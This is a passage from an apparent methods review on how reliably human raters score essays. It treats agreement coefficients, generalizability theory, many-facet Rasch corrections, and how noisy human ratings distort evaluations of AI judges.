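All the statistics that compare disagreement with the spread of scores depend on which essays the raters read. Suppose the same raters now score ten essays of nearly equal quality. A gives one 3, eight 4s and one 5. B still scores every essay one point lower than A. C again differs from A by one point on six essays, scoring three higher and three lower.

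| Statistic | A and B, wide spread | A and B, narrow spread | A and C, wide spread | A and C, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
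| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

C makes the same mistakes on both sets, but the QWK between A and C falls by half, from "almost perfect" agreement to "moderate" by the conventional labels that *Beyond Holistic Scores* uses. On both sets, the mean squared difference between A and C is 0.6 and the residual variance in the ICC is 0.33. Only the variance between essays changes, from 1.33 to 0.22. B's constant strictness leaves the correlation at 1 on both sets, but on the narrow set that strictness is larger than most of the differences between essays, so alpha drops below zero.

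The lower figures correctly show that these raters can't separate essays of nearly equal quality very well, but that doesn't mean the raters are careless. Raters who get a high figure on a mixture of excellent and terrible essays may still be unable to choose between two good drafts. If a study reports the variance components or the mean squared difference alongside its coefficient, readers can separate the quality of the raters from how much the essays vary in quality.

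### The reliability of an average

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average score from the reliability of a single rater's scores. Each score is again a true score plus an error, and the scores are scaled so that each rater's have a variance of 1. If two raters' errors are unrelated, their scores share only the true score, so the correlation *r* between them equals the true-score variance, and the error variance is 1 − *r*.

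Averaging *k* raters leaves the true-score variance at *r* and divides the error variance by *k*. Reliability is the true-score share of the total:

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose individual raters' scores correlate at 0.31, a low figure of the kind researchers have reported for expert readers. The average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.93/1.62 = 0.57. Five raters give 0.69 and nine give 0.80. Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before, and a reliability of 0.90 would take about twenty raters.

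The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that all the raters are equally reliable. *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores* (Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues, 2015) reports a Dutch study in which juries of three, drawn from a pool of 32 student teachers, scored texts by 11- and 12-year-olds. Across the twelve writing tasks, the average reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, and that of a jury from 0.73 to 0.86. The formula predicts the jury figures to within 0.02, but this is not an independent test, because both sets of figures come from the same statistical model. Individual raters varied widely around those averages, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.37. A jury with several of the weaker raters would have been less reliable than the formula predicts from the average.

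The averaged figure rises with the number of raters, so comparing it with a single-rater figure from another study is a mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine annotators score 300 short answers by a small language model from 0 to 100, and found a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators and an ICC of 0.996. Putting 0.967 and nine raters into the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.996, so the higher number adds no evidence about the annotators. Only 60 of the answers were to writing questions. The rest included arithmetic and factual questions, for which annotators can often tell right from wrong, so the high figures are weak evidence of how well raters agree on essays.

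The gap between the ICC for a single rating and the ICC for an average is much wider when individual raters are less reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had trained evaluators rate one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. Depending on the criterion, the ICC was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rating and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three, which the researchers describe as acceptable or good. With nine equally reliable raters, the averaged ICC would have been about 0.9. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that the individual raters agreed closely.

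Han and colleagues' averaged figures are probably a little too high as well. The study used an ICC for consistency, which ignores differences in how strict raters are. That form suits a design in which the same raters score everything, because a strict rater then lowers every average equally. But three of the four evaluators scored each interpretation, and which three varied, so an interpretation that the strictest evaluator didn't score would get a higher average even if it was no better.

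ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement among raters who represent a larger population, while ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) measure consistency among a fixed set of raters. The second symbol shows whether the ICC is for a single rating (1) or the average of k ratings (k). *Where Student Teachers Struggle* is a good example of full reporting because it gives absolute-agreement ICCs of 0.76 to 0.87 and specifies that they are for the average of two raters. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives a reliability of 0.61 to 0.77 for a single rater.

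The right reliability figure depends on how the study uses the scores. If the reference score for each essay is the average of three experts' scores, the figure for averaged scores applies. If the study uses one expert's score for each essay, the single-rater figure applies, even if a second expert scored a sample to check agreement.

### Generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error as a single quantity that shrinks as ratings are added. *Generalizability theory* splits the variance in scores by source, so researchers can work out which kind of extra data would help most. Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory* (1992), describes it as a combination of classical test theory and the analysis of variance, with its own set of concepts.

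When everyone writes on the same task, the parts are the three used in the ICC, namely essay, rater and residual. When several students each write on several tasks and every rater scores everything, there are seven parts:

σ²(score) = σ²(student) + σ²(task) + σ²(rater) + σ²(student × task) + σ²(student × rater) + σ²(task × rater) + σ²(residual)

The task part measures how much tasks differ in average difficulty, and the rater part measures how much raters differ in severity. A large student × task part means that students' ranking changes from one task to another, and a large student × rater part likewise means that it changes between raters.

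Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to writing in Mandarin by 30 students at American colleges. Each student wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained raters scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. For the emails, the variance was:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Student | 0.504 |
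| Task | 0.103 |
| Rater | 0.096 |
| Student × task | 0.297 |
| Student × rater | 0.054 |
| Task × rater | 0.004 |
| Residual | 0.088 |

The raters mostly agreed on how to rank the students. The students' writing was much less consistent, and someone who wrote a good first email often wrote a weaker second one.

The next step is to project how reliable the students' average scores would be under other designs. With *n* tasks and *m* raters, the reliability of the ranking is:

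σ²(student) / (σ²(student) + σ²(student × task)/n + σ²(student × rater)/m + σ²(residual)/(n·m))

The parts for task and rater drop out because a hard task or a strict rater lowers every student's score equally. They return if the scores have to meet a fixed pass mark. For the emails, the formula gives:

| Raters | 1 task | 2 tasks | 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
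| 4 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The reliability of four ratings per student therefore depends on how they are divided between raters and emails. It is 0.60 with four raters scoring one email, 0.72 with two raters scoring two emails, and 0.77 with one rater scoring four emails. With a single email, no number of raters would raise it above 0.63. All these figures are rough because they are based on only 30 students and two raters.

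Other studies also found that tasks matter more than raters. In *Generalizability of writing scores*, five raters scored four essays from each of 89 pupils, and tasks generally contributed more to the variation in scores than raters did. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* reports that two readers' scores for the same piece of coursework correlated at 0.70, but the average over two pieces had an estimated reliability of only 0.54. In the most extreme result, from Bouwer and colleagues, pupils wrote twelve texts in four genres, and only 10% of the variance in scores came from general writing skill. The pupils were all in the same school year, so a narrow spread of ability may partly explain the low figure. Bouwer and colleagues concluded that judging a pupil's writing takes at least three texts in each of four genres, with two raters for each text.

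These results concern how well scores measure a *writer*. When scores are used to measure the quality of a particular essay, the student × task part no longer counts as error, because it reflects a real difference between two texts. Song and colleagues calculated reliability both ways for one rater and one task. It was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails when they treated the task as fixed, but 0.57 and 0.54 when they treated it as a sample from many possible tasks. The higher figures apply to testing whether an AI judge scores given essays as experts do, and the lower ones to claims that a student or language model writes well in general.

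The Spearman–Brown formula is inaccurate when there is more than one source of error. Brennan shows this with an invented data set in which three tasks and two raters give a reliability of 0.74. The formula predicts that doubling the number of tasks would raise reliability to 0.85, but the correct figure is 0.82. The increase is smaller because doubling the tasks halves the error that comes from tasks, but the same two raters score all six, so their individual preferences still affect the results.

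A study can separate only the sources of error it varied. Gao, Brennan and Guo, in *GMAT® AWA and Generalizability Theory*, point out that students usually do each task only once, so a large student × task variance component may include the effect of a bad day. Similarly, a study in which every rater used the same rubric can't show how much the scores would change under another rubric.

The method also works for AI judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two sources accounted for most of the variance in its applications. The largest source was most often the choice of judge, and repeating the same request contributed much less. Averaging ten scores from one AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for averaging scores from several judges.

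Generalizability theory measures how much raters differ in severity overall but does not correct any individual score. The *many-facet Rasch model*, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains, treats the rater as a separate factor, so that a writer's ability, a task's difficulty and a rater's severity each get their own estimate. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it works with log-odds:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = ability − task difficulty − severity − difficulty of step k

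If the raters scored enough of the same essays, the model can detect that rater B is strict and raise the estimates for the essays that only B scored. It can't correct for C's kind of inconsistency, because C was neither strict nor lenient on average.

### Errors that raters share

A bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for longer essays, is part of the true score, so averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. It also makes the raters look more reliable, because alpha, the ICC and generalizability theory all treat its effect on the scores as a real difference between essays.

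The correlation of 0.31 between single raters could come partly from a shared taste for long essays. Suppose quality accounts for 0.21 of the variance in scores and this taste for the other 0.10, and, for simplicity, that length is unrelated to quality. The average of nine raters still has a reliability of 0.80, but its correlation with quality is 0.74, compared with 0.90 if the raters had agreed only about quality. As more raters are added, the reliability approaches 1.00, but the correlation with quality approaches only 0.82. Calculations on the scores alone cannot distinguish these two situations, because both produce the same correlations between raters.

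Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) warns that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in ratings. One common check is to mix essays that experts have already scored into each rater's pile. This can expose a mistake that a whole group of newly trained raters shares, unless the experts make it too.

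Some evidence suggests that certain texts are hard for raters in general. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, differences between scoring teams, test items and raters together accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in scoring accuracy, while the individual response had a considerable influence. The study measured the size of each error but not its direction, so it does not show whether averaging scores from a larger panel would cancel these errors out.

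## How far experts agree about writing, and why they differ

Experts who score essays without a shared rubric agree only a little more than they would by chance. The best-known evidence comes from *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study for the Educational Testing Service. In it, 53 distinguished readers graded the same 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no common rubric because they wanted to see how people grade when left to themselves.

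The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If grades are roughly normally distributed, two readers with that correlation will agree on which of two randomly chosen papers is better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got seven, eight or nine of the nine possible grades. Much of this variety comes from the number of readers. If the 53 readers had correlated at 0.70, and each had spread their grades in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two grades, a middling paper would still have received about six different grades. With a correlation of 0.31, the same calculation gives about eight. The correlation is the fairer measure of agreement because it doesn't get worse as more readers join the panel.

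The average of all 53 grades was also far more reliable than a single reader's grade. Its reliability, by the Spearman–Brown formula, is about 0.96, so a second panel of similar readers would have produced nearly the same ranking.

Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. This may be because the English teachers were closest to a common idea of good writing, or because they graded more consistently. Grades with fewer random errors correlate more highly with everyone else's grades.

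### Five schools of thought

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to random error and the private preferences of individual readers. To find patterns in the rest, they used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying causes behind a large table of correlations. Psychologists usually apply it to tests, but this study applied it to readers, looking for groups whose members agreed more with one another than with the other readers.

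Suppose that, among four hypothetical readers, the grades of A and B correlate at 0.5, as do those of C and D, while every other pair correlates at 0.2. The average correlation is 0.3, close to the real median, but the readers clearly fall into two groups. Their grades can be described as having three parts. A general judgment shared by all four readers accounts for 20% of the variance in each reader's grades, a taste shared only within each group accounts for another 30%, and the remaining half is particular to each reader.

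In the real data, the analysis found five such groups, or "schools of thought". Each responded mainly to one quality: ideas, form, flavor (roughly, style and personality), mechanics, or wording.

Later doubts about the five schools begin with the mathematics. A, B, C and D can also be described without a separate general judgment, as two schools whose views correlate at 0.4. Both descriptions reproduce every correlation, so the analyst has to choose between them. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, point to an appendix in which Diederich and colleagues acknowledged that their choice had "discounted" a general factor. They also reported there that a single factor lay behind the correlations among the schools. Haswell and Elliot conclude that the study had verified the holistic score, a single mark for the whole essay.

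That conclusion goes too far, because a general factor can exist alongside schools of thought, and Diederich and colleagues reported both. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, so the general factor can't have explained much more than a third of the variance in a typical reader's grades.

An earlier study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), found weaker evidence of schools among readers. It analysed the correlations among 20 readers of 38 essays and found a large general factor and three weak group factors, which Torgerson and Green thought might be due to chance. With only 38 essays, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15, so some readers will seem to form groups by chance. With Diederich's 300 papers, the standard error is about 0.05, so his groups are harder to dismiss as chance, though their number and names still depend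 on the analysts' choices.

Other critics have objected to how people used the results. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, reports that several scholars, including himself in earlier work, had called the study reductive because it condensed readers' varied responses into five factors. He defends Diederich by arguing that the factors, and the scoring scale Diederich later built on them, were meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences. On that reading, the five factors describe what these readers responded to, and adopting them in a rubric as the definition of good writing needs further justification.

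### Trained raters with a rubric

Trained raters who apply a rubric usually agree much more closely. ASAP is a public collection of student essays used to test automated scoring. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the correlation between ASAP's human raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the writing prompt. On the same assumptions as before, two raters would agree on which of two random essays is better 72% of the time at the lowest correlation and 82% at the highest.

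We can't attribute the whole difference from 0.31 to training and rubrics, because the essays, scales and raters also differed. But Diederich's students varied so widely in ability that a narrow range of quality, a common cause of low correlations, is a poor explanation for his result.

Agreement also depends on the task, as the range within ASAP shows. In Ann Coward's 1950 study, which Haswell and Elliot summarise, 100 candidates for the American Foreign Service wrote on four tasks. Readers agreed least (0.44 to 0.63) about a 300-word report on a table of statistics.

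Raters also score the same essay differently on different occasions. According to Haswell and Elliot, Douglas Finlayson estimated in 1951 that one marker's scores for the same children's essays on two occasions would correlate at only 0.69. Two markers can't agree with each other better than they agree with themselves unless they make the same random errors. A correlation of 0.85 between two ASAP raters therefore means they were more consistent with themselves than Finlayson's markers were.

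### Public examinations

Official figures from England show how much experienced examiners still disagree. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million pairs of marks from four exam boards in summer 2017. Most pairs came from "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already given a "definitive" mark. Boards mix seeds into each examiner's pile to compare the examiner's marks with the definitive ones.

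The probability that a candidate would receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification. The probability of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 in every qualification.

The probability of receiving the right grade depends on how wide the grades are as well as how accurate the marks are, so a probability of 0.52 doesn't mean that examiners' marks were nearly random. Suppose an examiner's marks typically differ from the definitive ones by 4, and each grade covers 10 marks. A candidate in the middle of a grade has a 79% chance of receiving the right grade, while a candidate one mark above the lower boundary has only a 59% chance. If each grade covered 20 marks, the candidate in the middle would have a 99% chance.

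A probability of 0.52 implies a typical marking difference of a little under two-thirds of a grade. A difference of that size would also put about 97% of candidates within one grade, which fits the other result. This estimate ignores the top and bottom grades and assumes that candidates are evenly spread within the others.

The figure for English is probably low because English answers leave more room for differences of opinion. Rhead and colleagues say that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, and that counting all of those marks as correct would raise the probabilities. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because England's exams regulator, Ofqual, reports that examiners have on average examined for 10 years and taught for 20.

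Other features of the data could bias the figures either way. Marking would look more consistent than it is if a board chose unusually easy answers as seeds, or if examiners remembered the marks of seeds they had seen before. It would look less consistent than it is if the seeds were unusually difficult. The definitive mark may also be wrong, especially where most examiners give a different one.

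Rhead and colleagues also reviewed international studies of questions worth six marks. Markers gave exactly the same mark 46% to 75% of the time, and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. England's rates were mostly similar and barely changed between 2013 and 2017.

### AI-written and creative text

Even trained raters can agree less about text written by language models than about examination essays. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of news summaries, most of them machine-written. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, QWK was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence.

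Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call these low QWK values an artefact of skewed scores, since many summaries got a 7. On factual accuracy, for example, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time. But the low values also reflect a real problem for researchers who want to compare summaries. If most summaries look nearly perfect to the raters, their scores can't distinguish one summary from another very well.

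Professional writers may agree even less about creativity. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, 9% of writers' individual votes on the most unusually worded expressions were "creative", and 21% of those expressions received at least one such vote. That second figure would have been 9% if the writers had agreed perfectly and about 24% if they had voted independently at the same rate, so their agreement was much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded and cover only one kind of expression. Judging a single phrase may also be harder than judging a whole essay.

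### Severity and use of the scale

Some disagreements arise because some readers grade more harshly than others. This doesn't explain the low correlation in Diederich's study, because a constant difference between readers' scores doesn't affect correlation. Differences in harshness also explained very little of the disagreement between Edgeworth's two examiners.

An examiner's severity can also vary along the scale. She may be generous with excellent essays but reluctant to give the lowest passing score, and her average would not show this. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found, in both a simulation and real data, that such differences affected pass–fail decisions. Other raters avoid both ends of the scale, a habit called *centrality*, which brings the scores of good and bad essays closer together.

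### Halo

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2018) introduces a study by Engelhard, Wang and Wind in which 20 raters and three experts scored 100 essays by American seventh-graders. They scored ideas and organisation together, and language separately. As an example of the halo effect, Engelhard and colleagues cite earlier work in which some raters tended to give adjacent scores for two distinct aspects of writing.

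The summary ratings show a pattern that a halo effect would produce. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report an average internal-consistency coefficient of 0.85 for the four criteria, which implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of criteria. Two raters scoring the *same* criterion reached a QWK of 0.50 at best. A rater's coherence score may therefore predict that rater's coverage score better than it predicts another rater's coherence score.

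The correlations could also have causes other than halo. One criterion was overall quality, which should correlate with the other three, and a strict rater who scores everything low would also strengthen the correlations. To distinguish halo from a real connection between qualities, researchers could have different raters score different criteria. If the correlation between coherence and coverage then fell sharply, the original raters' overall impressions had probably inflated it.

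Raters may also form an overall impression too early. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*, describes the complaint that raters who give a single holistic score read hastily and base the score on first impressions. Such raters would most underrate an essay with a clumsy opening and an excellent argument.

### Drift and order

A rater's standard may change during a long scoring session. Suppose a rater steadily becomes one point stricter over 100 essays. If she scores 50 first drafts and then 50 revisions, the revisions will lose half a point on average compared with the drafts, which would hide a real improvement of the same size.

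A rating can also depend on the essay the rater read just before. An ordinary essay may look worse after an excellent one and better after a terrible one. The model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) allows for both effects, whereas earlier models generally assume that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the essays.

Shuffling the essays removes the systematic disadvantage for revisions, but each rater needs a different order. If every rater reads the same weak essay just after a brilliant one, they will all tend to underrate it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the low score is right.

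### Different ideas of good writing

Raters can notice the same strengths and weaknesses in an essay but weigh them differently. Suppose two raters give identical scores for content and for language, but one weights them 70:30 and the other 30:70. If content and language scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the raters' totals correlate at 0.72. If content and language correlate at 0.5, which might be more realistic, the totals correlate at 0.90.

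Different weights alone are therefore unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.31 between Diederich's readers. The readers probably also valued different qualities altogether, disagreed about whether a paper had them, or graded inconsistently. A rubric that fixes the weights removes only one of these sources of disagreement. It can make content worth 40% of the grade, but readers still have to decide whether an argument is convincing.

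### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which estimates raters' severity separately from writers' ability, also works for individual texts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish replace the writer's ability with the text's quality (θ) and the task's difficulty with the criterion's difficulty. They still subtract the rater's severity (ρ) and the difficulty of each step up the scale (τ), but they give each rater separate values of τ so the model can detect centrality as well as severity.

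In the simplest case, a rater either passes or fails an essay, and the log-odds of passing are θ − ρ. Suppose a strict rater has a severity of 1 and a lenient one has a severity of −1. Any essay's odds of passing are then e² ≈ 7.4 times higher with the lenient rater. So among essays that only one of them passes, there should be about 7.4 passed by the lenient rater for each one passed by the strict rater, whether the essays are good or bad.

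The difference in severity between two raters can be estimated without knowing how good the essays are. If both judge the same 100 essays, and the lenient rater passes 37 that the strict one fails while the strict rater passes 5 that the lenient one fails, the estimated difference is log(37/5) = 2.0.

The model can then adjust scores for essays that only one of them read. On a four-point scale with τ values of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the expected scores for two essays are:

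| Essay | Strict rater (ρ = 1) | Average rater (ρ = 0) | Lenient rater (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (θ = 1) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Q (θ = 0) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

If the strict rater reads P and the lenient rater reads Q, the weaker essay, Q, will tend to get the higher score. The model corrects for this by estimating the scores an average rater would give, 3.1 for P and 2.5 for Q. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) used such "fair averages" as the reference scores for essays by second-language learners.

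The correction works only if shared essays connect the strict and lenient raters, either directly or through other raters. Otherwise, a low average could come from a harsh rater or a weak set of essays, and the model can't separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per text, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

The model also requires each rater to be equally severe on every essay. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch analysts expect the data to fit the model, whereas most statisticians adjust the model to fit the data. If the strict rater is harsh only about informal essays, a single severity estimate will overcorrect her scores for formal ones. Checking the fit can reveal this pattern, but not whether she is wrong to mark informal essays down. The model also can't correct for a preference that all the raters share.

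### Correcting the ratings of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and several versions of OpenAI's language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

Correction changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 did best among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After correction, two models trained on human feedback took the top two places, ahead of even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models because unusually lenient or harsh raters had scored some of them.

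There are convincing reasons to correct raw ratings in general, but also reasons to doubt this particular ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, without changing the order much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each source, because they could not estimate a single model that included the source as a factor. The separate scales may not have the same zero point, so a source could move up the ranking just because its scale shifted. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept and call for a larger sample.

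A simpler check would compare two sources only on articles where the same rater scored both. Each rater's constant severity then cancels out, so no model is needed.

### Whether disagreement is information

Some researchers treat disagreement among raters as noise, and others think it contains information that averaging removes. Suppose ten experts all give one essay a 5, while another essay gets five 2s and five 8s. Both average 5, and only the full set of ratings shows that the experts disagreed about the second essay. An AI judge that gives each essay a 5 would match the averages perfectly, even though no expert gave the second essay that score.

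Disagreement among experts is informative only if they would rate the essays similarly again. Experts who gave the second essay a 2 probably have a stable objection to it if they would give it a 2 again next month, but if half of them would switch to an 8, the split was mostly random.

Diederich's and Finlayson's results together give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between readers is stable, although they studied different readers and essays. A correlation of 0.31 between readers suggests that about 31% of the variance in one reader's grades is common to all readers. If a reader's grades correlate at 0.69 with his own later grades for the same essays, another 38% is stable but personal to him, and the remaining 31% is inconsistency. On these figures, slightly more than half of the disagreement between readers would recur if they graded the essays again. Any study could make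 the same calculation for its own raters by having them rescore a few essays without seeing their first scores.

Even when a reader disagrees with others consistently, the disagreement may reflect the reader's preferences more than the essay's quality. One reader may always penalise contractions, while another always notices a gap in the argument that most people miss. Both give low scores, so the scores alone don't distinguish them. Written reasons can help, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good.

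A small panel can't estimate the distribution of expert scores for an essay. Three scores of 2, 5 and 8 could come from a sharply divisive essay or from three slightly careless raters. With three ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it, while with 20 ratings it runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times.

The case for a single score is that most decisions need one. A university has to admit or reject a candidate, and averaging the readers' scores removes much of the inconsistency. Haswell and Elliot describe a 1940 examination in Devon in which four teachers independently scored each of about 2,500 pupils' essays on a 13-point scale. The examiners averaged the scores, however far apart they were, and the county used the system for nine years. At the University of Chicago from 1943, by contrast, two readers who disagreed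 reread the paper together and settled on a compromise. Unless somebody keeps the original scores, this method erases the evidence that the paper was hard to judge.

Ofqual (2019) takes a position between these views. It accepts that an answer can have several legitimate marks, but says exam boards should not replace one legitimate mark with another on review. This limits appeals over matters of opinion. The rule works only if reviewers can tell a legitimate difference from a mistake, and poor marking could easily be excused as legitimate.

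For research, there is little reason to choose. Publishing every rater's scores costs almost nothing, and anyone who wants an average can calculate it.

### What training gains and may lose

Training raters on a rubric makes their scores agree more, but the scores aren't necessarily better, because training can increase agreement by teaching raters to ignore things. The same is true of exam boards' standardisation. Diederich wrote in 1946 that readers' marks come closer together after they have all marked the same four or five papers and compared results, though some discrepancies remain.

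Some early examiners thought that detailed criteria made the results worse. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the Devon examination, complained that when he marked by separate criteria, the obviously best essay often did not come top. This was one examiner's impression, but the risk is real. Instructions can also shape the scores directly. In Coward's study, the holistic readers had to use every point on the scale and place most essays near the middle, although there was no evidence that the candidates' ability followed that pattern.

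Whether the gain in agreement is worth a loss of coverage depends on the number of raters. Suppose that quality consists of two unrelated aspects of equal importance. Untrained raters respond to both, but correlate with one another at only 0.31. Training raises the correlation to 0.80 by getting everyone to score just one of the aspects. The correlation of the scores with quality is then:

| Raters per essay | Untrained | Trained |
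|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With one rater, the trained score is better even though it ignores half of quality. With two, trained and untrained scores are about equal. With nine, the untrained panel is far better, because averaging removes most of its errors but can't make up for what the trained panel ignores. Real training should ignore much less than half of quality, which would make it better for larger panels too. But a study with many raters has less to gain from a narrow rubric than an exam board that can afford only one examiner per essay.

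## How an AI judge is scored against imperfect human ratings

Random error in expert ratings lowers the correlation between an AI judge's scores and the experts' scores, however good the judge is. Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*. Its size follows from the equation *X* = *T* + *E*, where *X* is an expert's score, *T* is the essay's true score, and *E* is the error.

Let *S* be the judge's score. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the expert's errors, they vary with the expert's scores only because both vary with the true scores, so Cov(S, X) = Cov(S, T). Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation:

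Corr(S, X) = Cov(S, T) / (SD(S) × SD(X)) = Corr(S, T) × SD(T)/SD(X)

Reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), so the last fraction is its square root:

measured correlation = correlation with true scores × √reliability

Suppose one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and an AI judge's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.80. The judge's measured correlation with the expert would be 0.80 × √0.5 ≈ 0.57. A judge that reproduced every true score would reach only √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

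### Claims that a judge exceeds human agreement

Two experts with a reliability of 0.5 correlate with each other at only 0.50, because both sets of scores contain errors. The judge's 0.57 is higher, so a study could truthfully report that the judge "exceeds human agreement". The judge is indeed better than one expert, whose scores correlate with the true scores at √0.5 = 0.71. But it is slightly worse than the average of two experts, which correlates with the true scores at 0.82. The correlation rises to 0.87 for the average of three experts and 0.95 for the average of nine.

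An AI judge correlates better with a human rater than two raters do with each other whenever its correlation with true scores is above the square root of the raters' reliability. This threshold is low if the raters are inconsistent. The table shows the same judge's measured correlations with different raters.

| Correlation between two raters | Judge and one rater | Judge and mean of two raters | Judge and mean of nine raters |
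|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

When scored against one rater, the same judge easily beats human agreement if the raters are as inconsistent as Diederich's readers, who correlated at 0.31, but does not if they correlate at 0.70 or more.

In the row for 0.70, the judge correlates with the true scores at 0.80, while a single rater would correlate with them at 0.84. Yet the judge seems better than a rater, because it correlates with the mean of two raters at 0.73, and the two raters correlate with each other at only 0.70. This comparison is unfair because the judge's reference is an average, while each rater's reference is another single rater. To avoid this, researchers can compare the judge and a human rater with the same third set of scores.

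### One system and four groups of raters

Loukina and colleagues used a simulation to show the effect of rater quality. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6, then simulated 200 raters by adding random errors to those scores and rounding to whole numbers. The raters formed four groups of 50, with average correlations between pairs of raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. They also simulated 25 scoring systems of varying quality.

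One of the better systems had a correlation of 0.91 with the true scores. Its correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters came from the least consistent group and 0.86 when they came from the most consistent. The attenuation formula gives the same two numbers. A company might therefore reject or buy the same system depending on which group of raters it was tested against.

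A common remedy is to subtract the judge–human correlation from the human–human correlation. The difference is called *degradation*, and it is negative when the judge agreed with the raters better than they agreed with one another. For this one system, degradation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. Subtraction doesn't solve the problem because errors in both raters' scores lower the human–human correlation, while human error affects only one side of the judge–human correlation. The system therefore seemed to outperform the raters most when their scores were least reliable.

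Loukina and colleagues then tested each system against a different pair of raters, as happens when studies use different essays. Some nearly perfect systems ranked below some mediocre ones on degradation. When every system was tested against the same pair, the ranking was correct. Noisy ratings can therefore still show which of several judges is best if all are tested on the same large set of essays, but correlations from different studies are not comparable without a correction. Averaging ratings from more raters also works, although in this simulation stable results required at least ten additional ratings per response.

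### The customary thresholds

Testing organisations often use fixed thresholds to decide whether an automated score is good enough. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the usual ones, which Williamson and colleagues set out in 2012:

- a QWK or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70
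- degradation of less than 0.10
- a standardised mean difference of less than 0.15

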